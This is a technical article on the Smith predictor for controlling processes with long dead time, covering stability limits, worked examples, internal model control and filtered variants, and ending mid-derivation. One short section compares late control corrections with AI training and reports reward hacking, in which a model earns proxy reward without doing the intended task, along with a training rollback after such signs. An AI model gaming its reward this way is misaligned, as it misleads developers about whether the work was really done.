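# The Smith predictor: compensating for long delays with a model, and whether forecasting reward exploits does the same

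## Why does a long delay make feedback control hard?

A Smith predictor is a feedback controller for processes that respond late. It uses a model of the process to estimate what the process is doing now, and acts on that estimate while the measurements still show the past. Engineers developed it for industrial plants, where material takes time to travel through pipes and along belts. Ordinary feedback copes badly with such delays because the controller keeps making corrections before the effects of earlier ones show up in the measurements. It therefore tends to overshoot, as people do when they keep turning a shower tap before the water has had time to change temperature.

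*The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The warmer water takes time to come through the pipe, so the bather feels no change and turns the tap up further. When the warmer water arrives, it is far too hot. The bather then turns the tap down, again for too long, and the water goes cold. Each adjustment is based on the water the bather feels at that moment, but it affects only the water that arrives later.

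### The parts of a loop

The shower has the same parts as an industrial control loop. The *process* is what is being controlled, here the valve, the pipe and the water in it. The *controller* chooses the adjustments. In the shower it is the bather, and in a plant it is usually an algorithm. The *setpoint* is the value the controller should hold, and the *error* is the difference between the setpoint and the measurement. A *disturbance* is an influence on the process that the controller did not cause and its model does not contain, such as someone opening a tap elsewhere in the house. Feedback means computing each adjustment from the measured error. Engineers rely on it heavily because it works against disturbances that nobody foresaw, even with a rather poor description of the process.

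Processes can be slow in two ways, which Åström and Hägglund (2006) illustrate with a conveyor belt and a stirred tank in *Process Models*, a chapter of their textbook *Advanced PID Control*. Material put on the belt comes off the far end unchanged after a delay. This delay is the *dead time*, θ, during which an action has no visible effect on the measurement. In the tank, new inflow mixes with the old contents, so the concentration of the outflow starts to change immediately but takes a while to reach its new value. The tank's *time constant*, τ, is its volume divided by the flow through it. If the tank holds 600 litres and 10 litres flow through it each second, τ is 60 seconds, and after that time the concentration has made about 63 per cent of its total change.

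A controller can handle the second kind of slowness much more easily, because a tank shows some early effect of an adjustment, while a belt shows none until the dead time is over. Lessard's course notes, *Delay and delay margin*, give an example in which the process has a time constant of one second and the controller makes its correction proportional to the error. Without dead time, the loop stays stable however large the correction per unit of error (the controller's *gain*) is. A dead time of only 0.2 seconds limits the usable gain to about 8.4.

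### Transfer functions, and why a delay is e^(-θs)

Engineers describe each part of a feedback loop by its *transfer function*. Suppose the input to a part is the signal e^(st), where t is time and s is a number that may be complex. Depending on s, this signal can grow, decay or oscillate. If the part is linear and its properties do not change over time, its output is the same signal multiplied by a factor that depends on s. That factor is the part's transfer function. This makes parts in series easy to combine, because their transfer functions multiply.

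An integrator, which accumulates its input, has the transfer function 1/s, since the integral of e^(st) is e^(st)/s. The stirred tank has 1/(τs + 1). A pure delay repeats its input θ seconds later, so the input e^(st) produces the output e^(s(t-θ)), which equals e^(-θs) times e^(st). The transfer function of the delay is therefore e^(-θs). A process with dynamics G(s) followed by a dead time is G(s)e^(-θs), and the commonest model in process control, a tank at the end of a long pipe, is

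ke^(-θs)/(τs + 1),

where k is the process gain, the final change in output per unit of input.

Setting s = iω gives the response to a steady oscillation of frequency ω. Mirkin points out in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* that a delay does not change the size of the oscillation but adds a lag of θω radians, which grows with frequency. With a dead time of 10 seconds, a temperature swing that takes ten minutes per cycle reaches the sensor with a phase lag of about 6 degrees, which hardly matters. A swing that takes 20 seconds per cycle arrives half a cycle late. The controller then adds heat when the water is already at its hottest, which strengthens the swing.

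### The limit for an integrating loop

How fast a controller may act follows from a very simple loop. Multiply the transfer functions of controller and process to get the *loop transfer function* L(s), and suppose that the result is an integrator with a delay:

L(s) = e^(-θs)/(λs).

In ordinary time this is the equation y′(t) = −y(t − θ)/λ, where y is the deviation from the setpoint. It is Budd's shower equation, with 1/λ as the strength of the bather's reaction. Without the delay, the deviation would shrink by 63 per cent every λ seconds, so a small λ means aggressive control.

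*Controller Design*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the condition under which a loop can sustain an oscillation by itself: L(iω) = −1 at some frequency. A signal at that frequency must come back from its trip around the loop with its size unchanged and half a cycle late. (Feedback subtracts the returning signal, and subtracting something half a cycle late amounts to adding it on time.) In the integrating loop the size is 1/(λω), which equals one at ω = 1/λ. The integrator contributes a lag of a quarter cycle at every frequency. So the dead time may use up only the other quarter before the loop reaches the limit. At this frequency a quarter cycle lasts πλ/2 seconds, and the loop is stable only if

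θ/λ < π/2.

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the behavior of this equation changes with θ/λ. Up to 1/e, about 0.37, a constant initial deviation dies away without crossing zero. Between 1/e and the limit of π/2, it swings back and forth, with each swing smaller than the last. At exactly π/2 the swings can persist at constant size, and beyond it they grow. The table shows three cases that Budd plots, for a shower that starts 10 degrees too cold.

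| θ/λ | What happens to the water |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | It warms to the setpoint without overshooting |
| 1 | It overshoots to 5 degrees too hot, and later swings shrink |
| 2 | It overshoots to 15 degrees too hot, then falls to about 21 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing |

The middle case shows where the overshoot comes from. The first warmer water reaches the bather after one dead time. The temperature then climbs at a steady rate, because the adjustments now taking effect were all made when the water felt 10 degrees too cold. After a second dead time the water is exactly right and the bather stops turning the tap, but the pipe still holds one dead time's worth of adjustments made while the water felt too cold. As these arrive, they carry the temperature 5 degrees past the setpoint. With θ/λ = 2 the bather reacts twice as strongly to the same delayed temperature, so more correction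 is in the pipe when the water first feels right, and the overshoot exceeds the original error.

Plain feedback copes with a long delay by acting more slowly. With a dead time of one minute, λ must exceed 38 seconds for the loop to be stable, and it must be at least 163 seconds to avoid oscillation. Doubling the dead time doubles both figures. *Controller Design* gives a similar rule of thumb for processes in general: the dead time multiplied by the *crossover frequency*, the frequency at which the loop transfer function has magnitude one, must stay below one. Slowing the controller makes it weak against disturbances, because a disturbance goes uncorrected for at least the dead time and a slow controller then takes several more dead times to remove it.

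### PID control and two measures of robustness

The controller in most industrial loops is a PID controller or a simplified form of it. It adds up three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error's accumulated sum (its integral) and one to its rate of change (its derivative). Its transfer function is

C(s) = K_c(1 + 1/(T_i s) + T_d s),

where K_c is the gain, and the times T_i and T_d set the weight of the integral and derivative terms. The integral term removes errors that would otherwise persist, and the derivative term reacts to the direction in which the error is heading. Many loops omit the derivative term, which leaves a PI controller. According to Grimholt and Skogestad (2018), in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, PI control accounts for more than 95 per cent of control applications in the process industry. Neither version keeps an explicit account of the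 corrections still in the pipe, which is what a Smith predictor adds.

The integrating loop is quite realistic. If a PI controller's integral time T_i equals the time constant τ of a tank with dead time θ, the controller cancels the tank's lag. The loop transfer function is then exactly e^(-θs)/(λs), with λ = τ/(kK_c), where k is the tank's gain and K_c is the controller's. Raising K_c lowers λ and brings θ/λ closer to the stability limit of π/2.

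A loop that is only just stable is of little use in a plant, because real processes drift. The dead time of a pipe, for example, grows whenever the flow falls. Engineers therefore want to know how much room a loop has. One measure is the *sensitivity peak*, Ms, the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency:

Ms = max over ω of |1/(1 + L(iω))|.

The quantity inside the bars is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. If feedback reduces this ratio below one at some frequencies, then for stable systems, under fairly general conditions, it must rise above one at others, by Bode's integral theorem. A lower peak, Ms, is safer because the loop gain can increase more before stability is lost. *Controller Design* shows that the gain can increase by a factor of at least 2 when Ms is 2, and at least 3.5 when Ms is 1.4.

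The other measure concerns delay directly. The *delay margin*, DM, is the smallest change in dead time that makes a stable loop unstable. For a loop with a single crossover frequency ω_c,

DM = PM/ω_c,

where PM, the phase margin, is the extra lag in radians that the loop can take at that frequency before it becomes unstable. Mirkin compares two loops with the same phase margin of 135 degrees, one a hundred times faster than the other. The slow loop remains stable with up to 23.6 seconds of added delay, the fast one with only 0.236. Where the loop transfer function has size one at several frequencies, each of them needs checking, and a generous phase margin at the first can hide a tiny delay margin at another.

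A common tuning rule, which Grimholt and Skogestad use as their benchmark, sets λ to twice the dead time for most of the processes they study. This gives comfortable values, with a sensitivity peak of 1.59 and a delay margin of about 2.1 dead times, so the dead time could triple without making the loop unstable. Setting λ equal to the dead time, as in the middle row of the table, raises the peak to about 3.1 and cuts the delay margin to 0.57 dead times.

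### When is a dead time long?

Whether a delay is long depends on the dead time, θ, relative to the time constant, τ. Ten seconds is negligible in a tank that needs an hour to respond, but long in a pipe where no mixing takes place. Åström and Hägglund use the *normalized dead time*, θ/(θ + τ), which runs from 0 for a pure lag to 1 for a pure delay, and control gets harder as it rises. Grimholt and Skogestad sort their test cases by τ/θ, which is 0 for a pure delay, 1 for a balanced process, 8 for a lag-dominant one and 20 for one close to an integrator. There is no sharp border between short and long delays, but a dead time longer than the time constant is long by either measure. Pathiran, Muniraj and colleagues, who study a PI controller with a built-in delay term, find that processes become very sensitive to changes in dead time once it exceeds three time constants.

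MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* presents a process with a dead time of 93.9 seconds and a time constant of 40.2 seconds, giving a normalized dead time of 0.70, as representative of many chemical processes. A PI controller keeps the process stable, but the loop takes about 600 seconds, more than six dead times, to settle after a setpoint change. Raising the gain speeds up the response but increases the overshoot and soon makes the loop unstable.

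### Late repairs in AI training

Developers of AI systems also correct errors late. In reinforcement learning, they score a model's attempts at a task and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the model being trained, described by how likely it is to produce each behaviour. The score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. A *reward exploit* is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task, and using one is *reward hacking*. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for failures or exploits before they occur in real use or training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes the usual remedy as a cycle in which researchers find hacks in the model's output, intervene, and watch for new ones. Developers therefore repair the proxy after the exploit has begun to earn reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and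 security efforts* (2026) reports that the company rolled back three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking, and changed the training tasks before resuming.

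## How does the Smith predictor cancel a known delay?

Otto J. M. Smith, a professor of electrical engineering at Berkeley, introduced the predictor in papers published in 1957 and 1959 and applied for a patent in January 1960. The patent, *Control system for use in control of loops with dead time*, describes plants that ordinary controllers handled badly. In a viscosity blender, pumps push two oils through pipes into a common mixing section. A viscometer samples the mixture near the far end, and a controller adjusts the valve for one of the oils. The dead time is the time the oil takes to flow from the valve to the sampling point. In a cold rolling mill, rollers press a metal sheet to the right thickness and an X-ray gauge measures the result downstream, so the dead time depends on the distance from the rollers to the gauge and the speed of the sheet.

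A rule of thumb at the time limited a proportional controller's gain to about the largest time constant divided by the dead time, so a long pipe, with its long dead time, allowed only a very small gain. Smith wanted a controller whose gain was not limited by the dead time.

One way to reduce the delay is to move the sensor. With a small, vigorous mixer right behind the blender's valves, a viscometer could measure the mixture almost immediately, and Smith recommends feeding this early measurement to a high-gain controller. Many plants have no place for such a sensor, so the Smith predictor calculates what it would measure.

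Smith first imagines the process without its dead time and tunes an ordinary controller for it. This *primary controller*, K, can be aggressive because the imaginary process responds at once. At best, the real plant can match the response of the imaginary loop one dead time late. The remaining task is to achieve this with the signals a real plant provides.

### The three signals

The predictor contains a *nominal model*, which is a copy of the process with dynamics G_n and dead time θ_n. The control signal u goes to the real process and to this copy at the same time. The copy produces two outputs:

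- y0 = G_n u, the output of the model without its delay
- yn = G_n e^(-θ_n s) u, the same signal one dead time later

In the shower, y0 is the calculated temperature of the water that is entering the pipe now. The delayed signal yn is the temperature that the water arriving at the bather should have, and the measurement y is the temperature it does have. The primary controller receives a combination of all three in place of the measurement:

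y_f = y − yn + y0.

It compares this signal with the setpoint r and computes u = K(r − y_f).

The difference y − yn is the part of the measurement that the model did not predict. If someone opens a tap elsewhere in the house and the water arrives 2 degrees colder than the model predicted, y − yn is −2. The predictor adds this to y0, so the controller treats the water now entering the pipe as 2 degrees colder than the model's estimate and turns up the hot tap. In *Overcoming the deadtime dilemma*, VanDoren therefore describes y − yn as an estimate of the disturbances. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the process, the difference is always zero.

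The same sum can be grouped as y + (y0 − yn), where the bracket is the predicted effect of adjustments made during the last dead time, which has not yet reached the sensor. *Predictive Control*, another chapter of Åström and Hägglund's textbook, interprets the predictor this way, as an ordinary controller that subtracts the effects of its own past actions from the error. The chapter contrasts this with the derivative term of a PID controller, which predicts by extending the measurement's recent trend in a straight line. This doesn't help right after an adjustment, because the measurement has not moved yet. The output's next movement depends mostly on adjustments the controller has already made, and the predictor has a record of those.

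When the process settles, y0 and yn are equal and the correction is zero. The controller then compares the real measurement with the setpoint, and if the loop is stable, its integral term can remove any lasting error even when the model's gain is somewhat wrong. This is why Smith could say that the extra loop does not alter the precision of the system.

Producing yn requires a device that holds a signal for one dead time, which was awkward in 1960. Smith suggested magnetic tape recorders for long delays. Other proposals were a string of pendulums coupled by springs and a rotating disc full of pegs. The input signal pushes the pegs in or out, and a mechanical feeler reads their positions after the disc has turned. Smith also designed vacuum-tube and pneumatic circuits with the approximate transfer function 1 − e^(-θs). When their input steps from zero to one, they output a pulse that lasts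 one dead time. A digital controller stores recent values of y0 in memory and reads them back later.

### The closed loop with an exact model

Suppose that G_n = G and θ_n = θ, that nothing disturbs the process and that everything starts at rest. The process and the delayed model then receive the same input and have the same transfer function, so

y = yn = Ge^(-θs)u.

These two terms cancel in the feedback signal, which leaves y_f = y0 = Gu. The controller's equation becomes u = K(r − Gu), and solving it for u gives

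u = K/(1 + KG) · r.

The output is this control signal passed through the process:

y = KG/(1 + KG) · e^(-θs) · r.

The fraction is the response of the imaginary loop without dead time, and the factor e^(-θs) delays it by θ. With the same primary controller and plain feedback, the result would have been

y = KGe^(-θs)/(1 + KGe^(-θs)) · r.

The difference lies in the denominator. A loop can oscillate by itself at any frequency where its denominator is zero, and the delay appears in the denominator only under plain feedback. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives the same result and makes the same distinction. The delay leaves the equation that decides stability but stays in the response. (The process must also be stable by itself, since a cancellation on paper can hide a growing signal inside the system.)

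The structure can also be derived backwards. Ask which single controller C, in an ordinary feedback loop around the delayed process, would produce the response above. Solving for C gives exactly one answer:

C = K/(1 + KG(1 − e^(-θs))).

This is the Smith predictor written as one block, with the difference between the two models in the denominator. Compared with K alone, the block adds a phase lead at some frequencies, which offsets the delay's lag θω. *Predictive Control* plots this lead for a dead time eight times the time constant, and it exceeds 800 degrees, more than two full cycles. An ideal predictor, e^(θs), would cancel the lag at every frequency without changing the size of any oscillation, but it would have to produce its output before receiving its input. The Smith predictor matches the ideal predictor's phase only around certain frequencies and changes the size of oscillations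 by large factors.

The same chapter simulates a process with a time constant of one second and dead times of 1 and 8 seconds. In both cases, the primary controller is a PI controller with a gain of 1.8 and an integral time of 0.45 seconds. After a setpoint change, the two outputs follow the same curve, but the output with the 8-second dead time follows it 7 seconds later. With plain feedback, the loop with the 8-second dead time would have to be about eight times slower.

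### A worked example

Grimholt and Skogestad use a process whose time constant and dead time are both 1, here in seconds:

G(s)e^(-θs) = e^(-s)/(s + 1).

Take the primary controller

K(s) = (s + 1)/(0.3s),

which is a PI controller with a gain of 3.33 and an integral time of 1 second. Its numerator cancels the tank's lag, so KG = 1/(0.3s), an integrator with λ = 0.3. The fraction KG/(1 + KG) is then 1/(0.3s + 1), and the full response to a setpoint change is

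e^(-s)/(0.3s + 1).

The output does not change for one second, then approaches the setpoint without overshoot. Its time constant is 0.3 seconds, shorter than the tank's own time constant of 1 second.

With plain feedback the same K gives an unstable loop, because θ/λ is 1/0.3, or 3.33, well above the limit of π/2. The predictor, as a single block, has the loop transfer function

L(s) = e^(-s)/(0.3s + 1 − e^(-s)).

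If we set this equal to −1, the condition for a self-sustaining signal, the delay terms cancel, leaving 0.3s + 1 = 0. The only solution is s = −3.33, which corresponds to a signal that dies away with a time constant of 0.3 seconds. In theory λ could be smaller, but the model's accuracy limits how far it can be reduced in practice.

Now let the setpoint step from 0 to 1 at time t = 0. From the formula for u above, the control signal and the undelayed model output are

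u(t) = 1 + 2.33e^(-t/0.3),
y0(t) = 1 − e^(-t/0.3).

| Time (s) | u | y0 | yn | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A constant input of 1 would eventually bring this process to the setpoint, but only at the tank's natural speed. The controller starts with an input of 3.33 to fill the tank faster, then removes the extra input as y0 rises. After one second, u is within 8 per cent of its final value. The measured output has not yet moved, so the controller has made nearly all of its adjustment based on the model. From t = 1 the measured output and yn rise together, so their difference stays at zero and the controller does not react to the rise.

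With the same K, plain feedback raises the control signal from 3.33 to 6.67 during the first second, when it should be falling. The measurement is still zero, so the error stays at 1 and the integral term keeps growing. The control inputs sent by t = 1 bring the output to 3.33 at t = 2, more than three times the setpoint, and the later swings are even larger.

The chemical tank in the previous section, which has a dead time of 93.9 seconds, shows the same effect on an industrial scale. In *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB®*, Gumussoy and Gahinet (2020) compare a PI controller with a gain of 0.1 against a Smith predictor whose primary controller has a gain of 0.5. The higher gain corresponds to a λ of roughly 14 seconds. Without the predictor, θ/λ would be about 6.6, four times the stability limit. With the predictor and an exact model, the output covers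 98 per cent of a setpoint change in about 150 seconds, including the 94 seconds of dead time. The PI loop takes about 600 seconds.

### Why the controller must subtract the delayed prediction

The Smith predictor subtracts yn because the sum of the measurement and the model's forecast, y + y0, would count the effects of the controller's adjustments twice. In the worked example, leaving out yn makes no difference for the first second, because y and yn are both zero. The effects of the first adjustments then reach the sensor and appear in y, although y0 has included them since the controller made those adjustments.

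At t = 1.3 the measurement is 0.63 and the undelayed model output is 0.72, so the sum is 1.35. The controller reacts to an overshoot of 35 per cent, although the real output has covered less than two thirds of the distance to the setpoint. It cuts the input sharply. The output still reaches 0.96 at t = 2 because of earlier adjustments, then falls to about 0.12 shortly after t = 3. The swings eventually die away, but the output settles at 0.5, where y and y0 add up to the setpoint of 1 and the controller therefore computes an error of zero.

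A warehouse manager who counts goods on order as stock has the same problem. When a delivery arrives, the manager must cross it off the list of orders, or the same goods will be counted twice and the warehouse will end up short. In the predictor, y corresponds to the stock on the shelf and y0 − yn to the list of orders. As yn rises, an adjustment comes off the list when its effect should reach the sensor. If the model's dead time is wrong, adjustments come off too early or too late, and the controller temporarily leaves out or double-counts some of them.

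Leaving out both y and yn would also avoid the double count. The controller would then act on y0 alone, and the setpoint response in the example would be perfect. But without a measurement, the controller could never correct a disturbance or an error in the model.

Smith arrives at the subtraction by the same reasoning. He starts with the imaginary loop, followed by the dead time, and adds negative feedback from the measured output, the only source of information about disturbances. This feedback would upset the loop's tuning, so he adds equal positive feedback to cancel it. In his first sketch, the positive feedback comes from the output itself and would cancel all of the negative feedback, including the part due to disturbances. In the next, it comes from a point before the disturbance enters, so it cancels only the part caused by the controller.

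### The same controller as internal model control

*Internal model control* is a second way to arrange the same parts. It runs only the delayed model alongside the process and subtracts the model's output from the measurement. A controller Q then acts on the setpoint minus this difference:

u = Q(r − (y − yn)).

To get there from the Smith predictor, write out its control law with y0 = G_n u:

u = K(r − (y − yn) − G_n u).

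Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives

Q = K/(1 + KG_n).

So every Smith predictor is an internal model controller. An internal model controller can also be converted to a Smith predictor, with K = Q/(1 − QG_n). Q contains the inner loop through y0, so that loop no longer appears in the diagram.

According to InformIT's textbook chapter *One-Degree of Freedom Internal Model Control*, the German researcher Frank first proposed this structure for process control in 1974. Brosilow recognized in 1979, more than twenty years after Smith's first paper, that it lay at the core of the Smith predictor. Morari and colleagues worked out the theory during the 1980s. Engineers also realized in those years that the same structure underlies *model predictive control*, a family of industrial methods that use a model to plan a series of adjustments ahead.

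Internal model control makes the choice of controller simpler. In the worked example

Q(s) = (s + 1)/(0.3s + 1).

The numerator of Q cancels the tank's lag, and the denominator replaces it with a faster one. The new time constant, 0.3 seconds, is the only free choice. Q leaves the delay in place, because cancelling it would require acting before the setpoint changes. Rivera, Morari and Skogestad (1986), in *Internal model control*, showed that for many models common in industry this procedure leads to a PID controller, sometimes with an added lag, and that the closed-loop time constant is its only tuning parameter. An operator can then adjust one number with an obvious meaning instead of the three interacting settings of an ordinary PID controller.

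The rearrangement also shows why a known delay cannot destabilize a Smith predictor. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the process, y − yn is zero and u is Qr. No signal travels around the outer loop, so none can come back half a cycle late and reinforce itself. The controller runs open loop, and the output is stable whenever Q and the process are stable. Sensor feedback affects u only when y differs from yn, either because a disturbance has reached the output or because the model is wrong.

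## What can it not do even with a perfect model, and how do later designs respond?

With an exact model, the controller can calculate the effect of its own adjustments before the sensor shows it, but it cannot do this for disturbances, which the model does not contain. The controller detects a disturbance only through y − yn, the part of the measurement that the model did not predict, and by then it is too late to prevent the first deviation. The harm depends on the process. A deviation in a stirred tank fades by itself, a wrong level in a storage tank persists, and a temperature error in an overheating reactor grows.

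### One dead time without correction

Take a predictor with an exact model and count all signals as deviations from a constant setpoint. If a disturbance d adds directly to the output, then y − yn equals d. The control law becomes u = −K(d + Gu), and the output is

y = (1 − T0e^(-θs))d, with T0 = KG/(1 + KG).

T0 is the response of the imaginary loop without dead time. The 1 in the bracket is the disturbance itself, and the other term is the correction, which arrives one dead time late. In the previous section's example, with a dead time of 1 second and a λ of 0.3 seconds, a sudden disturbance keeps its full size for one second and then shrinks with a time constant of 0.3 seconds. A disturbance that enters at the valve takes one dead time to reach the sensor, and the correction then takes another dead time.

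An ideal primary controller would make T0 equal to 1, which leaves a sensitivity of 1 − e^(-θs). *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes on robust control, gives this as the best achievable sensitivity for a process with dead time. For a disturbance oscillating at frequency ω, its magnitude is 2|sin(θω/2)|, so feedback weakens disturbances whose cycle lasts more than six dead times. If the cycle lasts two dead times, the correction arrives half a cycle late and doubles the disturbance. For the chemical tank, with a dead time of 93.9 seconds, even the ideal controller only starts to help when a cycle takes more than nine minutes. The notes approximate 1 − e^(-θs) by θs and conclude that the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in which feedback reduces disturbances, ends at about 1/θ. The same rule of thumb applies to plain feedback. The Smith predictor removes this limit for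 the response to setpoint changes, but not for the rejection of disturbances.

If a disturbance can't be measured or foreseen, no controller, including later designs, can change the first dead time of the output's deviation, because the controller can only respond to what has already happened and its action takes one dead time to reach the output. O'Dwyer and Ringwood (1999), in *A classification of techniques for the compensation of time delayed processes*, report that for a step disturbance the Smith predictor is the optimal controller if the aim is to minimize the variance of the output under a constraint.

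A controller can do better only with more information. If a second sensor measures the disturbance upstream, the controller can start to correct before the output moves. Engineers call this *feedforward*, and O'Dwyer and Ringwood note that it needs accurate knowledge of the process. If a disturbance follows a regular pattern, the controller can also use its past to predict it. *Control of dead-time process*, a 2022 review of designs based on the Smith predictor, describes a version that cancels sinusoidal disturbances of known frequency. A filter shifts the signal y − yn forward in phase by θω, so that the delayed correction matches the wave when it arrives. This works once the oscillation is steady, but it does not cancel the first swings.

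### What a slow process leaves behind

Suppose now that the disturbance adds to the control signal at the input of the process. The output is then

y = Ge^(-θs)(1 − T0e^(-θs))d.

The factor G in front keeps the time constants of the process in the disturbance response, however fast the primary controller makes T0. For example, suppose a stirred tank with a time constant of 60 seconds feeds a pipe with a dead time of 10 seconds, and the primary controller gives T0 = 1/(5s + 1). A setpoint change is 98 per cent complete after 30 seconds. If colder inflow then enters the tank and would cool the outflow by 10 degrees if uncorrected, the measured temperature falls to about 2 degrees below the setpoint within half a minute and takes minutes to recover.

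Recovery is slow because the control signal is u = −T0e^(-θs)d, which adds only enough heat to balance the colder inflow. The cold water that has meanwhile collected in the tank washes out at the tank's natural rate.

The *filtered Smith predictor*, which Normey-Rico and Camacho proposed in 2009, speeds this up by passing y − yn through a filter F before adding it to y0. The output becomes

y = Ge^(-θs)(1 − FT0e^(-θs))d.

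The response to setpoint changes stays the same, because y − yn is zero without a disturbance. The designer chooses F to meet two conditions. Its gain for constant signals must be 1, so that a lasting disturbance still leaves no lasting error. The bracket must also be zero at s = −1/60, which cancels the tank's slow mode. In this example

F(s) = (17.3s + 1)/(5s + 1)

satisfies both. The table compares the two versions.

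| Time after the disturbance (s) | Degrees too cold, plain predictor | Degrees too cold, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 140 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The columns are identical up to 20 seconds because no correction has reached the sensor yet. After that, the filter makes the controller overcorrect by design. For a short time, the controller adds up to 60 per cent more heat than the colder inflow takes away, which warms the water already in the tank. But the filter also multiplies rapid changes in y − yn by about 3.5, including those from sensor noise and model errors. *Control of dead-time process* also describes a filter that suppresses rapid changes, which makes the loop more tolerant of a wrong model but slows the rejection of disturbances.

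If the dead time is much longer than the time constant, the leftover deviation clears within a fraction of a dead time and hardly matters. The practical difficulty in such plants is often the number of settings. A Smith predictor with a PI controller has five of them: the controller's gain K_c and integral time T_i, and the model's gain, time constant and dead time. Hägglund's design in *A Predictive PI Controller for Processes with Long Dead Times* (1992) leaves only K_c, T_i and the dead time to the operator. It does so by taking the model's time constant to be T_i and its gain to be 1/K_c. The control law then shrinks to

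u = K_c(1 + 1/(T_i s))(r − y) − (1 − e^(-θs))/(T_i s) · u.

The last term is the sum of all control signals that have been sent but have yet to affect the output, divided by T_i. With these settings T0 is 1/(T_i s + 1), so the loop responds only as fast as the process does by itself. The predictive PI controller makes the Smith predictor easier to use but does not remove slow modes.

### A lasting error in an integrating process

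Some processes accumulate their input and have no resting level of their own. For example, if a pump draws a fixed flow from a storage tank, the level rises as long as more flows in than out. Such an *integrating process* has the transfer function e^(-θs)/s, in units where its gain is 1. Under a constant input disturbance d, a Smith predictor leaves a permanent error, even if the primary controller has integral action.

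To see why, suppose everything has settled. The level is constant, so the total input u + d must be zero and u = −d. The model's outputs y0 and yn are both integrals of u, with yn one dead time behind. Their difference is the amount the controller has sent during the last dead time, −θd. The integral action of K stops adjusting only when y + (y0 − yn) equals the setpoint r, which gives

y = r + θd.

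If an unknown leak takes 2 litres a minute and the dead time is 10 minutes, the tank stays permanently 20 litres below its setpoint. The same thing happens in the warehouse when five pallets go missing each day and deliveries take four days. The manager orders five extra pallets a day, so 20 are always on order. The manager counts these as future stock and sees no shortage, but the shelves stay 20 pallets short because each delivery only replaces pallets that have gone missing since it was ordered.

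A purely proportional controller with gain K_c does slightly worse, with an error of (θ + 1/K_c)d. *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) explains the error by treating the predictor as a single block. Its gain for constant signals is K_c/(1 + θK_c), which stays below 1/θ however large K_c is. Removing a constant error would require this gain to be infinite.

Abdel Fattah, Gesraha and Hanafy write in *Control of Integrating Dead Time Processes with Long Time Delay* that neither a PID controller nor a Smith predictor can reject such a disturbance. This claim is too strong for the PID controller. Its integral term acts on the real measurement, so any tuning that keeps the loop stable eventually removes the error.

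Watanabe and Ito repaired the predictor in 1981 by changing the undelayed model. Their structure replaces G with another transfer function, G̃, when it computes y0. The error disappears if G̃u and the delayed output Ge^(-θs)u become equal once u is constant. For the integrating process,

G̃ = 1/(s(θs + 1))

meets the condition, because a lag with time constant θ holds back a steady ramp by exactly as much as a dead time of θ does. The sum y0 − yn then settles at zero, and the integral action works on the real error again. With this choice, however, the primary controller has to deal with an extra lag as long as the dead time. Abdel Fattah and colleagues list slow and very oscillatory responses as the main disadvantage of Watanabe and Ito's design.

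*A new Smith predictor for controlling a process with an integrator* (Åström, Hang and Lim, 1994) splits the controller into one part for setpoint changes and another for disturbances, so an engineer can tune each without affecting the other. But according to Abdel Fattah and colleagues, the design has many parameters and no effective rules for choosing them. Several later papers reduced the number of parameters, but usually gave up some robustness or the separation itself.

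Abdel Fattah and colleagues' own design, which builds on the 1994 one, shows how different the two jobs are. Their test process has a dead time of 20 seconds. They give the setpoint part a time constant of 2 seconds, a tenth of the dead time. The disturbance part works in a loop that still contains the delay, and their tuning rule sets its λ to 28 seconds, 1.4 times the dead time. This is between the two settings for plain feedback in the first section, where λ was one and two times the dead time, although here a derivative term adds some stability.

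### Why the predictor fails on an unstable process

In an *unstable process*, small deviations grow by themselves. An example is a reactor in which a higher temperature speeds up a reaction that releases heat. The simplest transfer function is

G(s)e^(-θs) = e^(-θs)/(s − p),

where the *unstable pole* p is the rate of growth. A deviation grows in proportion to e^(pt) and doubles every 0.69/p seconds.

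The Smith predictor cannot stabilize this process with any primary controller. The response to an input disturbance is again Ge^(-θs)(1 − T0e^(-θs)). At s = p, G is infinite, so T0 = KG/(1 + KG) equals 1, and the bracket equals 1 − e^(-pθ). To cancel the growing mode the bracket would have to be zero, which happens only for p = 0. A single integrator therefore escapes with a constant error, while for any positive p the deviation grows without limit. (A primary controller that cancels the pole does not help, since the growing signal then remains hidden inside the loop.)

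This happens because the predictor adds y − yn to y0 unchanged, as if the deviation measured now will still be the same size when the correction arrives. By then, the deviation has grown by a factor of e^(pθ), so the correction is always too small by that factor and the remaining deviation keeps growing.

A filtered Smith predictor can supply the missing factor. Its filter must satisfy F(p) = e^(pθ) and, as before, have a gain of 1 for constant signals. *Control of dead-time process* works through an example with p equal to 1 per second and a dead time of 2 seconds, so a deviation grows more than sevenfold before the controller can influence it. The filter's gain for the fastest signals is almost 10. After a step disturbance, the output does not move for 2 seconds, then diverges for another 2 seconds until the first correction takes effect. It settles about 7 seconds after that.

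The filter cancels the growing mode mathematically, but a program that ran the unstable model alongside the process would let tiny numerical errors grow until they swamped the prediction. The designer therefore has to do the cancellation algebraically and program the simplified formula.

### Predicting from the measured state

Another family of designs drops the running copy of the process and starts each prediction from the latest measurement. These designs use the *state* of the process, the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines everything it will do. For the simple unstable process the state is one number, x, with

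x′(t) = px(t) + u(t − θ).

Solving this equation over one dead time gives

x(t + θ) = e^(pθ)x(t) + ∫ e^(p(t−r))u(r) dr, with r running from t − θ to t.

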